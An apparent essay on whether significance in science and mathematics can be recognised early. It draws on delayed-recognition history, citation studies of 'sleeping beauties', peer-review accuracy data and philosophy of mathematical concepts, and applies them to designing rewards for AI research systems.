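Long before Copernicus, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the earth circles the sun. He did so in the third century BC (the Dwarkesh Podcast essay mistakenly gives the second). His idea implied that the stars would appear to shift each year as the earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. This shift, called parallax, is too small to see with the naked eye. Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus published his model.

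A strict tester of theories could have rejected Brahe's model, in which the earth stands still, in 1729, about a century before the 1838 date Patel uses. That year James Bradley reported a yearly wobble in the positions of stars, different from the one measured in 1838, and explained it by the earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light. Few astronomers needed convincing by then. Kepler had corrected the inaccuracy of Copernicus's model in 1609 by replacing its circles with ellipses, and Newton had explained the ellipses in 1687.

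Simplicity would not have settled the matter in 1543 either. Tao told Patel that Copernicus's theory was a lot simpler than Ptolemy's, but Patel argues in an essay that it wasn't. Ptolemy had used an off-centre point, the equant, around which a planet appears to move at a steady rate. Copernicus disliked the equant and had to add extra small circles to replace it. Which model is simpler depends on what one counts, so anyone who wants to reward simplicity would first have to decide what to count.

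One delay in chemistry lasted about a century. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, then tried using fractions of hydrogen's weight as the unit, but the fractions looked less natural as measurements improved. In the 1910s physicists and chemists found the explanation when they discovered isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. About three in four chlorine atoms have weight 35 and the rest have weight 37, so the average is (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5. Prout's proposal was nearly right for individual atoms, but chemists had been weighing mixtures of isotopes.

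General relativity was recognised much sooner. It explained Mercury's orbit and predicted how far the sun would bend starlight. British astronomers measured roughly that amount during an eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory. Recognition and use were separate here too, since few physicists worked on the theory from the late 1920s to the 1950s.

Some ideas looked just as good and failed. In 1596 Kepler proposed that the five Platonic solids, regular shapes such as the cube, fit exactly between the spheres that carry the six planets then known. If a cube fits between the spheres of Saturn and Jupiter, Saturn would have to be √3, or about 1.73, times as far from the sun as Jupiter. The modern figure is 1.84. In Tao's account to Patel, Kepler thought the scheme beautiful, but when he obtained Brahe's observations it was off by roughly 10%.

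Bode's law made accurate predictions for longer before it failed. Johann Titius stated it in 1766 and Johann Bode made it popular. With the earth's distance from the sun as 1, it puts the planets at 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2 and 10.0, where each number after the first is 0.4 plus a term that keeps doubling. The next number is 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. No planet was known at 2.8 until Giuseppe Piazzi found the small body Ceres there in 1801. But the law was a numerical fluke, and it put the next planet, Neptune, at 38.8 when its actual distance is 30.1.

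Tao compares Bode's law with Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year and which Kepler also fitted to only six planets. Kepler's law became part of physics, while Bode's became a curiosity. A careful judge could still have seen some difference in advance, because Kepler's law matches all six planets to within about 1%, while Bode's misses Mars and Saturn by about 5%.

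| Idea | Proposed | What counted for or against it | Years | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth circles the sun | 1543 | Kepler's ellipses (1609), Bradley's wobble (1729), parallax (1838) | 66, 186 or 295 | Kept |
| Atomic weights are whole numbers | 1815 | Isotopes (1913) | 98 | Kept in altered form |
| General relativity | 1915 | Eclipse measurements (1919) | 4 | Kept |
| An unseen planet disturbs Uranus | 1846 | Discovery of Neptune (1846) | Under 1 | Kept |
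| An unseen planet, Vulcan, disturbs Mercury | 1859 | General relativity (1915) | 56 | Dropped |
| Bode's law | 1766 | Neptune's distance (1846) | 80 | Dropped |
| Platonic solids between the planets | 1596 | Brahe's observations (soon after 1600) | Under 15 | Dropped |

Four of these ideas took more than fifty years to settle, and two of them were wrong, so a long delay isn't evidence that an idea is deep.

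### Lakatos's criterion

Patel's essay divides research programmes into progressive and regressive ones. The distinction comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called the second kind degenerating and discussed Prout at length. For Lakatos, a programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. When an observation conflicts with the core, supporters protect it by changing other assumptions, for instance by proposing an unseen planet. The programme is progressive if these changes predict new facts, some of which are then observed, and degenerating if they only accommodate known facts.

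Newton's programme was progressive in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune within a month of Le Verrier's final prediction. Newtonians also predicted a planet called Vulcan, but astronomers did not find it. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay retells Lakatos's imaginary story of how Newtonians might have carried on after such a failure. They could say that the planet is too small for existing telescopes, then that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, then that a magnetic field has disturbed the instruments on the satellite sent to find the dust. Each excuse leads to a new prediction, and confirming any of these predictions would have been a triumph.

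One could turn the criterion into a reward by giving credit for each confirmed prediction of something new. The prediction of Neptune would have earned credit within weeks. But Bode's law would have earned it twice, in 1781 and 1801, before it failed, and Prout's followers would have received none for most of a century. Lakatos accepted that his criterion can be applied only in hindsight, and that a degenerating programme can recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit offers no guidance, because someone who has waited thirty years can always wait another thirty.

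### The ideas nobody remembers

People retell these cases because the ideas eventually succeeded. Hardly anyone writes about the planetary schemes that astronomers rightly ignored. A list of neglected ideas that later succeeded therefore can't show how often neglected ideas succeed. The same bias can hide valuable work that was lost. If Galois's friend had thrown the manuscripts away, nobody could cite them as a case of delayed recognition.

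Estimating how often neglected work is later recognised requires starting with neglected papers and following them forward. Lachance and Larivière (2014), in *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition*, selected papers that nobody had cited for ten full years and tracked their later citations. A paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal is usually called a *sleeping beauty*. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming one.

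A reward that favoured neglected work would therefore favour about 999 failures for each late success. Patel's proposal to keep many AI scientists working stubbornly on unfashionable programmes faces similar odds, if programmes succeed about as rarely as papers do. The proposal could still be worthwhile if the rare successes are large enough, but nobody could tell from the scientists' stubbornness which of them to believe.

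### Counting sleeping beauties

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, collected examples of delayed recognition through the 1980s and then became sceptical. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) traced the 450,000 research and review articles in the index's 1980 edition. They looked for papers that were rarely cited for five years but highly cited over the next fifteen, with at least 50 citations or ten times the journal's average impact over 20 years. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, of which about seven were in mathematics.

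The published rate makes delayed recognition look rarer than it is among important papers, because it is a share of all papers, most of which never become important. If 1% of the papers, or 4,500, ended up highly cited, the 60 would make up 1.3% of those. That is a hundred times the published rate but still small, so Glänzel and Garfield could reasonably say that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years, at least if one measures significance by citations.

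van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, introduced the fairy-tale name. Scientists whose work he evaluated sometimes told him that they were ahead of their time, like Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 work on heredity took biologists 34 years to catch up with, and he wanted an answer for them. He searched about 20 million articles for papers with at most one citation a year over a period of five to ten years, and then counted their citations in the next four. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, only 48 slept for ten years in this sense and then received more than 20 citations in the following four.

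He also fitted a formula to the counts. The number of sleeping beauties is inversely proportional to the length of sleep raised to the power 2.7 and to the later citation rate raised to the power 6.6. Doubling the length of sleep makes sleeping beauties about 6.5 times rarer, and doubling the later citation rate makes them almost 100 times rarer.

His most extreme find was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a symmetry between kinds of particle. Nobody cited it for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague at his institute, where Romans had once worked, remembered the paper. The paper had 64 citations within four years. If the colleague hadn't remembered it, Polchinski might well have got the credit for the whole idea.

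How many papers qualify depends heavily on the thresholds. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) applied them to Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition, which other people cited only ten times in its first 25 years. Garfield's test requires ten or fewer citations in the first decade and a tenfold rise in the second. His paper fails both conditions, because he cited it too often himself in the first decade and it received only four citations in the second. Mir and Ausloos conclude that it is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's test, because it received 20 citations from 2007 to 2010. But it narrowly misses, because van Raan's lowest class for an awakened paper starts at 21.

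### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, got rid of the thresholds. They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from its first year to its best year. The beauty coefficient B measures how far the actual citations fall below that line. If c_t is the number of citations in year t, counting the year of publication as 0, and m is the year with the most citations, then

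B = sum over t = 0, …, m of [ (c_m − c_0) · t/m + c_0 − c_t ] / max(1, c_t).

For example, a paper might receive 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps between it and the citation counts are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. The three nonzero gaps fall in years with no citations, so each is divided by 1, and they add up to B = 15. Early citations lower B by shrinking the gap and, when a year has more than one, by increasing the divisor.

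| Citations by year | Line | Contributions to B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0 + 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 + 0 | 15 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published since 1900, and for 384,649 physics papers. B varies continuously, with no natural break between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and the team concludes that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". This is consistent with the small counts from 2004, because Van Raan also found a continuous distribution and extreme cases are rare in both data sets.

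Ke's team set the cutoff at the top 0.1% of papers by B, so one paper in a thousand lies above it by definition, however common delay is. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) nevertheless treats this share as showing that delayed recognition is ten times as common as Glänzel and Garfield thought. The cutoff is also low, at a B of about 90. A paper that goes uncited for 20 years and then gets ten citations in one year scores 95.

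The highest scores belong to a 1906 paper on adsorption, the way molecules stick to a surface (B = 11,600), and a 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide (10,769). Researchers began citing both heavily only after 2000. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete ranks fourteenth. Among the 1,000 most extreme cases, about 80% get at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline, so most of the people who eventually valued these papers were not the ones who had first overlooked them. A referee from the original field who saw little use for such a paper might have been right about what that field needed.

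Luck could explain some awakenings. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists choosing references at random, and one simulated paper sleeps for ten years before its citations rise sharply. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, found that a standard random model produces moderate sleeping beauties but not extreme ones. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations between physics papers while keeping the order of dates, B never rose above 30, whereas the real maximum was 1,722. The extreme cases therefore need another explanation, but not necessarily that early readers overlooked their value. Eleven of the top fifteen papers woke between 1997 and 2007, when the literature was growing fast, old papers were becoming easy to find online, and nanotechnology had created demand for old surface chemistry.

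### Delays for novel papers

Conceptual breakthroughs are unusual, so averages over all of science may understate their delays. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied 1,056,936 articles from 2001. The 2017 journal version used 661,643, according to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018). They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. About 11% of papers qualified, and the top 1% in each field counted as highly novel.

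Over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds than a comparable conventional one of being among the most cited 1% in its field. It was less likely to be in that group during the first three years, and its advantage appeared from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, and their advantage came from citations in other fields, with no clear gain in their own. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top group, 40% higher odds raise that to about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel papers are still outside it after 14 years.

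Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, came closer to measuring new concepts. They analysed 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020 and mapped the research topics in each field, adding a line between two topics when a paper first dealt with both. Sometimes a new line joins two topics that were already linked through other topics, closing a loop around an empty region that the team calls a knowledge gap. For example, Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper on using DNA molecules to solve a small routing puzzle closed a loop of five topics between molecular biology and computer science. A little over two years later, another paper connected DNA computing to logic circuits, which added a line across the gap.

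Only 0.84% of papers open such a gap. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, the team found that in their first five years these papers receive 6.1% fewer citations than papers with no new pairing, but over twenty years they receive 31.4% more. The difference reverses at about eight years. Papers that make a new pairing without opening a gap show a weaker version of the same pattern, with 1.9% fewer citations over five years and 6.0% more over twenty.

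A shortfall of 6% is far from neglect. Adleman's paper had 253 citations within five years, and a 1991 report on carbon nanotubes that also opened a gap had 602. But early citations don't show how much better such papers will eventually do. The measure would be useful to anyone designing a reward if it could be computed on the day of publication, but its topic labels come from a later classification of the whole literature, and a topic may have its own label partly because it later became a field. Kedrick and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their tests of high citation and disruptiveness with topics taken directly from the papers' texts.

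In both sets of results, the typical delay in recognising unusual work is between four and ten years. Delays as long as Galois's are very rare.

### What referees can see

Early citations measure how quickly people use an idea. Referees are supposed to judge an idea before anyone has used it, so their record is a better test of whether its significance can be recognised in advance.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of peer review in 2014. Two independent committees judged the same 166 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that about half the variation in scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient referees, was personal opinion that other referees did not share. They also compared scores with citations seven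 years after the conference. Among all 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the referees were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference is statistical. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

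Evidence from other fields suggests that referees do somewhat better there. Economists often post drafts before publication, so David Card and Stefano DellaVigna could follow the papers that top economics journals rejected. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to become among the most cited, and that the recommendations predicted citations even among rejected papers.

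Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest appeared elsewhere. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the accepted papers were cited more on average, but that the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them before sending them to referees. The 62 were only one in thirteen of the published papers, so random selection would also have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result could therefore be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the editors could recognise the very best work.

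*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares referees' scores for machine learning papers with the papers' citations over two years. It reports a rank correlation of 0.18 for the 1,000 most cited accepted papers in its data, and 0.49 for the 1,000 most cited rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Selecting papers by citations distorts both figures. The second is also hard to reconcile with the average scores, since referees gave the most cited hundred of these rejected papers an average of 5.3 out of 10 and the least cited hundred 5.1.

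*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) compares authors' rankings of their own papers with referees' scores as predictors of citations. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, 1,342 researchers with several submissions ranked their own. The team matched 1,527 papers to citation records for the following 16 months. Among accepted papers, those the authors ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 13.8. When the team sorted the same authors' papers by referees' final scores, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but the referees scored it below the same authors' other submissions.

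Authors evidently knew something that referees missed. Su and colleagues found that neither self-citation nor early posting online explained the result, although authors may also promote their favourite papers more. A ranking of one's own papers is harder to inflate than a score, because raising one paper means lowering another.

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations after seven years, and the two recent studies counted them after two years or less, so these results concern early popularity. Even weak correlations are better than luck, so it is implausible that significance is wholly invisible at the start. But the results do not show that anyone in 1831 could have picked out an idea that mathematicians would need in 1870.

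### What citations leave out

Citation studies also miss ideas that were never published, such as those a referee persuaded the author to drop or the author never submitted. Ke and colleagues left out the roughly 12.8 million papers in their main database that had no citations, more than a third of the total. Some of those may be worthless and others may be valuable but not yet recognised, and no one can tell which from the data.

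Citation counts also miss the use of ideas so widely known that people stop citing the source. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions is fourth on Ke and colleagues' mathematics list, with an awakening in 2006, but the paper's result, Jensen's inequality, had been in textbooks for most of the century. The same list includes Hermann Weyl's 1912 paper on the frequencies at which a body can vibrate, although physicists and mathematicians built on it long before its supposed awakening in 2002. In these cases, B reflects a change in citation habits.

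The critics' argument is about concepts, and one concept can be spread over many papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper is a founding text of principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few combined ones. The paper has a B of 3,978 and an awakening date of 2002. Harold Hotelling's 1933 paper, which developed the method, has its own entry, with an awakening date of 1994. Statisticians and psychologists were using principal components decades before either date. Also, many papers with high scores contain no new concept. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering are oriented towards applications, like the recipe for graphite oxide.

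## Whether significance is discovered or made by later users

Citation studies use an idea's later use as evidence of its value. Some mathematicians and philosophers hold that later use is what makes an idea valuable, so a new concept has no significance for a judge to detect until people use it. Others hold that a good concept is good from the day somebody writes it down, and that an expert can sometimes see this. A reward would have to track later use under the first view, and a quality the concept already has under the second.

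### A definition that looked like a trick

The philosopher Jamie Tappenden provides some of the best evidence that a concept's value can be present from the start. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, he observes that mathematicians often aim to find the "right" definition in their research, and count finding it as an advance in knowledge. One of his examples, the Legendre symbol, looks artificial at first.

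For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 if it does not. For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the symbol is 1 for n = 1, 2 and 4, and −1 for n = 3, 5 and 6.

The symbol helps to state the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Leonhard Euler conjectured from examples and Gauss proved decades later. The law connects two questions that seem unrelated, whether p is a square for q and whether q is a square for p. The answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. For instance, 3 is not a square for 7, but 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it is a square for 3. With the symbol, the law needs no separate cases:

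(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

A sceptic could object that the cases have only moved into the symbol's definition. Anyone can produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for things that are one or the other. Tappenden replies that we can settle mathematically whether the symbol is such a trick. The symbol's value for a product is the product of its values for the factors. For p = 7, both 3 and 5 have the value −1, and their product 15, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, has the value (−1) × (−1) = 1. Much later, mathematicians found a far more general function, the Artin symbol, with a reciprocity law that covers cubes and higher powers. The Legendre symbol is its special case for squares.

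A judge in 1800 could have proved that, apart from the function that is always 1, the Legendre symbol is the only way to assign 1 or −1 to the remainders 1 to p − 1 that respects multiplication. Any such rule must give every square the value 1, and if it gives −1 to one non-square, it must give −1 to all of them. This uniqueness is good evidence against a trick. But the judge could not have known about the Artin symbol, which is Tappenden's main evidence. By Tappenden's count, the work leading to it took nearly 200 years from Euler.

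His other example is harder for the discovery view. Schools teach that a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Mathematicians also use a second definition, which requires a prime that divides a product to divide one of the factors. The two definitions give the same primes among whole numbers, but they differ in some larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b whole. There, 6 equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and 2 divides 6 but neither factor, so 2 is prime by the school definition but not by the second. Algebraists gave the word "prime" to the second definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it.

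Tappenden treats this choice as a discovery about what matters in primes. But both definitions give the same list of primes among the whole numbers, so a judge who knew only whole numbers could not have used that list to choose between them. Even if the second definition was already better, it was better for the mathematics that people went on to do, and a community that never left the whole numbers would have had less reason to prefer it.

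### What correct proofs can lack

Mathematicians on both sides of this question mostly agree that correctness is not enough. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people understand and think more clearly. He compared producing correct results without understanding to printing out the first 10,000 primes and finding that one did not want them.

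Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, turn this attitude into an argument. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and argue that correctness does not make a proof valuable for mathematics. A correct proof may establish something trivial, or something about structures that have no connection with the rest of mathematics. Even a proof of an interesting theorem falls short if no human can learn from it why the theorem is true.

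Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that an incorrect proof can be valuable. Henri Poincaré's papers founding algebraic topology, the study of shapes by algebraic means, were full of errors. He wrongly asserted that a certain algebraic test identifies the three-dimensional sphere. Finding his mistake led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and four mathematicians were awarded Fields Medals for work on it and related problems, though one declined. A checker would have given no reward to the false assertion that led to this work.

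Defenders of formal correctness can accept most of this. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad holds that an informal proof justifies a theorem only if a formal proof could be made from it, but he also writes in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. On such a view, a proof justifies belief because it is correct, but people should want it for its other virtues. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that a position like this may be compatible with theirs. The critics of RLVR need only the claim that correctness does not guarantee value, which both sides accept.

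Weatherall and Wolfson's claims about AI judges are more contentious. They accept that an AI system might learn to predict which definitions and theorems mathematicians will find interesting, but they worry that it would extrapolate from the taste of a fixed group, although mathematicians' interests have changed over every fifty-year period. This is a problem for any reward model trained on today's judgements. They also worry that even a system with constant human feedback would produce its theorems for the wrong reasons, so its text would contribute nothing until a mathematician engaged with it. That objection concerns who made the contribution, but a reader who understands symmetry better because of a definition gains the same understanding whatever the author's reasons were.

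### Zero points for definitions

Mathematicians may want understanding, but *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes an unwritten rule of their profession that "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems. David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, takes his evidence from his own career. In one preprint he replaced the axioms of Garside theory, a specialised part of group theory, with slightly more general ones. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem took only a few pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal.

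He then used one of its definitions to solve a well-known problem about groups generated by reflections, and the resulting theorem made his reputation. He saw the David who proved it as a "social parasite" on the better mathematician who had written the definitions. *Maths is built on concepts, all the way down* quotes him as saying that, in this system, mathematicians created value with concepts but could earn a living only with theorems.

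Thurston had already argued that the emphasis on credit for theorems slows mathematics down. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used that work as an example when they criticised mathematics that runs ahead of its proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses, but complained that he had moved the discussion away from reliability and honest labelling.

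Their concern suggests the best defence of the theorem economy. Anyone can claim that a definition is deep, but other people can check a solution to an old problem. Bessis's career partly supports this defence. His definition proved useful in solving a famous problem, so a system that rewarded only theorems still brought him some credit and spread the idea. The system produced a good definition even though it had no way of recognising one. It was less good at getting the groundwork written up, and other people eventually supplied much of it in a 700-page book. It would also have given no reward for a concept that reorganised a subject without solving a famous problem.

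### Seventy years of groupoids

Heinrich Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926 as a generalisation of groups, and seventy years later their supporters were still trying to persuade other mathematicians to use them. Corfield uses this dispute in *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation* to study how mathematicians judge importance.

One can combine any two elements of a group, but two elements of a groupoid only if the first ends where the second begins. Ronald Brown explained the difference with road trips. Round trips from Bangor, the Welsh town where he worked, form a group if retracing one's steps counts as staying at home. Trips between all pairs of cities form a groupoid, since a trip from London to Birmingham can be followed only by a trip that starts in Birmingham.

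The critics' best argument rests on a theorem that both sides accept. If we fix one route from Bangor to every other city, each trip from London to Birmingham corresponds to a round trip from Bangor that takes the fixed route to London, makes the trip, and returns from Birmingham by its fixed route. The group of round trips from Bangor therefore contains all the complexity, and the groupoid adds only a list of cities. This works for any groupoid whose objects are all connected. Defenders replied that the same objection would count against finite-dimensional vector spaces, which are classified by a single number, and that the interesting cases have extra geometric structure. They also disliked having to choose the fixed routes, because the choice is arbitrary.

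A calculation about the circle shows what the defenders valued. Topologists describe a shape by the loops one can draw on it, and van Kampen's theorem lets them work out the loops of a whole shape from those of two overlapping pieces. Suppose the shape is a circle and the pieces are two overlapping arcs. Every loop on either arc can be shrunk to a point, and the arcs overlap in two separate places, so the version of the theorem for groups does not apply. The version for groupoids allows a base point in each overlap. Going from one base point to the other along the first arc and back along the second gives the loop round the circle. Mathematicians already knew the answer by other methods, so a checker would have recorded no new result.

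Corfield sorts the reasons that mathematicians give for calling a development important into five kinds. Groupoids did well on some and badly on others.

| Reason for importance | Record of groupoids |
|---|---|
| Allows new calculations or solves old conjectures | No clear success |
| Connects existing fields | A common framework for several parts of geometry and analysis |
| Organises existing results better | The circle follows from van Kampen's theorem |
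| Opens new fields | Higher-dimensional algebra |
| Has uses outside mathematics | Physics, decades later |

He blames the slow acceptance of groupoids on their lack of early success in the first and last rows, which are also the easiest to check. A designer who built a reward from the easiest measurements would have neglected groupoids too.

Expert opinion would not have been a safe substitute. One textbook called groupoids "an interesting curiosity", while the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota counted them among the key ideas of contemporary mathematics. Corfield thinks mathematicians give different weights to the five reasons. If so, averaging their scores would hide a disagreement about aims.

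The supporters had one kind of evidence that depends less on taste. *Mathematical Reality* (2008), a post on a mathematics blog, calls a concept natural if mathematicians "bump up against" it in their work, unlike concepts that somebody could invent for fun and nobody would need to study. George Mackey ran into groupoids in a distant field and called them virtual groups. More than a dozen researchers separately invented a related structure, each giving it a different name. Such convergence is hard to explain as fashion. But Corfield thinks it would be foolhardy to pass a timeless verdict even on category theory, the more general framework he considers the best current candidate for organising mathematical concepts.

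### Base ten and other accidents

Tao's doubts about rewarding fruitfulness rest on cases in which a different choice might easily have become standard. He told Patel that base ten is far more useful than Roman numerals, but that there is nothing special about ten, and people keep it because everyone else uses it. Computers might have used three-valued trits instead of bits. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was the first to capture language well, but another design might have done so first and become the standard.

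The numeral example combines place value with the choice of base ten, and only the choice of base ten supports Tao. Place value lets a person multiply 47 by 36 digit by digit, in base ten or any other base. The first person to use it had that advantage over Roman numerals even though nobody else used it. The advantage of ten over twelve comes almost entirely from other people's habits. Twelve has more divisors than ten, so a third is exactly 0.4 in base twelve. One can therefore ask how much of any concept's advantage would remain for a lone user. A lone user of Galois's criterion could still tell which quintics have solutions in radicals, even without textbooks or theory built by others.

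Galois's successors remade his theory, so the idea that people finally valued was partly their work. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) offers a way to combine the view that significance is discovered with the view that later users make it. It treats a claim of fruitfulness as a prediction, usually unspoken, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. When a new device solves a problem, mathematicians may not know whether it is a method that will work elsewhere or a trick that works only once. The answer depends on the mathematics, but they may have to use the device for a long time to find out.

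Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the community a much larger part in determining significance. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that mathematicians used to measure achievement by the hard problems they solved, which spared them from having to say what mattered. AI systems can now produce proofs at scale, so people must decide what matters openly. All theorems are equally true and few have direct practical uses, so he says their significance comes from the value people assign to them. That value can legitimately fall when proofs become easy to produce, just as the price of gold would fall if people learned to make it.

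The analogy also shows the limit of his argument. Alchemy would ruin the price of gold without changing how well gold conducts electricity. Similarly, mathematicians can decide that a theorem no longer deserves prestige, but they can't make a definition shorten a proof by agreeing that it does. Braverman could answer, correctly, that they still choose which proofs are worth shortening. But once people have chosen their aims, it is partly a matter of fact which concepts serve them. A reward for significance would therefore need both a statement of aims from people and an estimate of how well a concept serves those aims.

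### Forecasts that make themselves true

If a concept's value is present at the start, a reward fails to recognise it only because the judge is poor. Developers could improve the judge, without changing the concept's value, by giving it more mathematics to read or better tests, such as tests of whether the concept is unique and free of arbitrary choices.

If an idea becomes valuable because people take it up, a reward for it is a forecast of what a community will do, and people may change their behaviour in response to that forecast. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome a *performative prediction*. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money.

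Early in his career, Thurston saw something similar happen to the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, after he proved a series of major theorems about them. Mathematicians began advising one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Students stopped entering, and within a few years most people had left. Thurston thought that many approachable questions remained. He blamed the departures on papers that were hard to learn from and on the lack of credit left for others. The forecast that the field would soon be finished helped drive people away, and a citation count would have made the forecast look accurate.

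A widely used reward could make one definition more common than another that is just as good. Suppose definitions A and B are equally good, and 52 of last year's 100 papers used A. Developers train a reward model to predict the more popular definition, so it learns to prefer A. AI systems trained with this reward now write half of each year's 100 papers and always use A. People write the other half, and they use A at the same rate as it appeared in all papers the year before.

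| Year | AI papers using A | Human papers using A | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | – | – | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| 2 | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| 3 | 50 | 44 | 94 |

The reward model correctly predicted that A would win. If four of the original papers had used B instead of A, B would have had the 52 and would have won by the same margins. The model would have been equally accurate in both cases, without any information about either definition.

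The same process can favour the worse definition. Suppose instead that B is better, and that 35 of the 50 human papers use it every year regardless of what the AI systems do. The other 15 human papers and all 50 AI papers use A, so A still has a majority, with 65 papers out of 100. Anyone who checked the reward against later use would conclude that the reward had worked.

Weatherall and Wolfson describe a milder version of this loop, in which AI results make mathematicians interested in new topics and AI systems then produce more work on those topics. Human fashions work in a similar way, so the loop alone is no reason to reject a reward. But developers would need evidence unaffected by the reward. They could withhold its scores from some research groups and compare which definitions those groups adopt, or they could measure something that popularity does not change, such as how much each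 definition shortens a fixed set of proofs.

### Whose uptake counts

The reward's designers would also have to decide whose use of a concept counts, and their choice matters more if AI systems become the main readers and writers of mathematics. Thurston wrote of helping *people* to understand (his italics). He later wrote that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians", according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019). Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Braverman makes humans "the ultimate reference point". On these views, a concept that only AI systems use has no significance of its own until people learn it.

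The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) leaves the question a little more open. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* contrasts a checklist model, in which progress means proving the problems that people have listed as major, with a generative encounter model. In the second model, progress has no fixed end, and its direction depends for now on negotiation about what humans want and experience.

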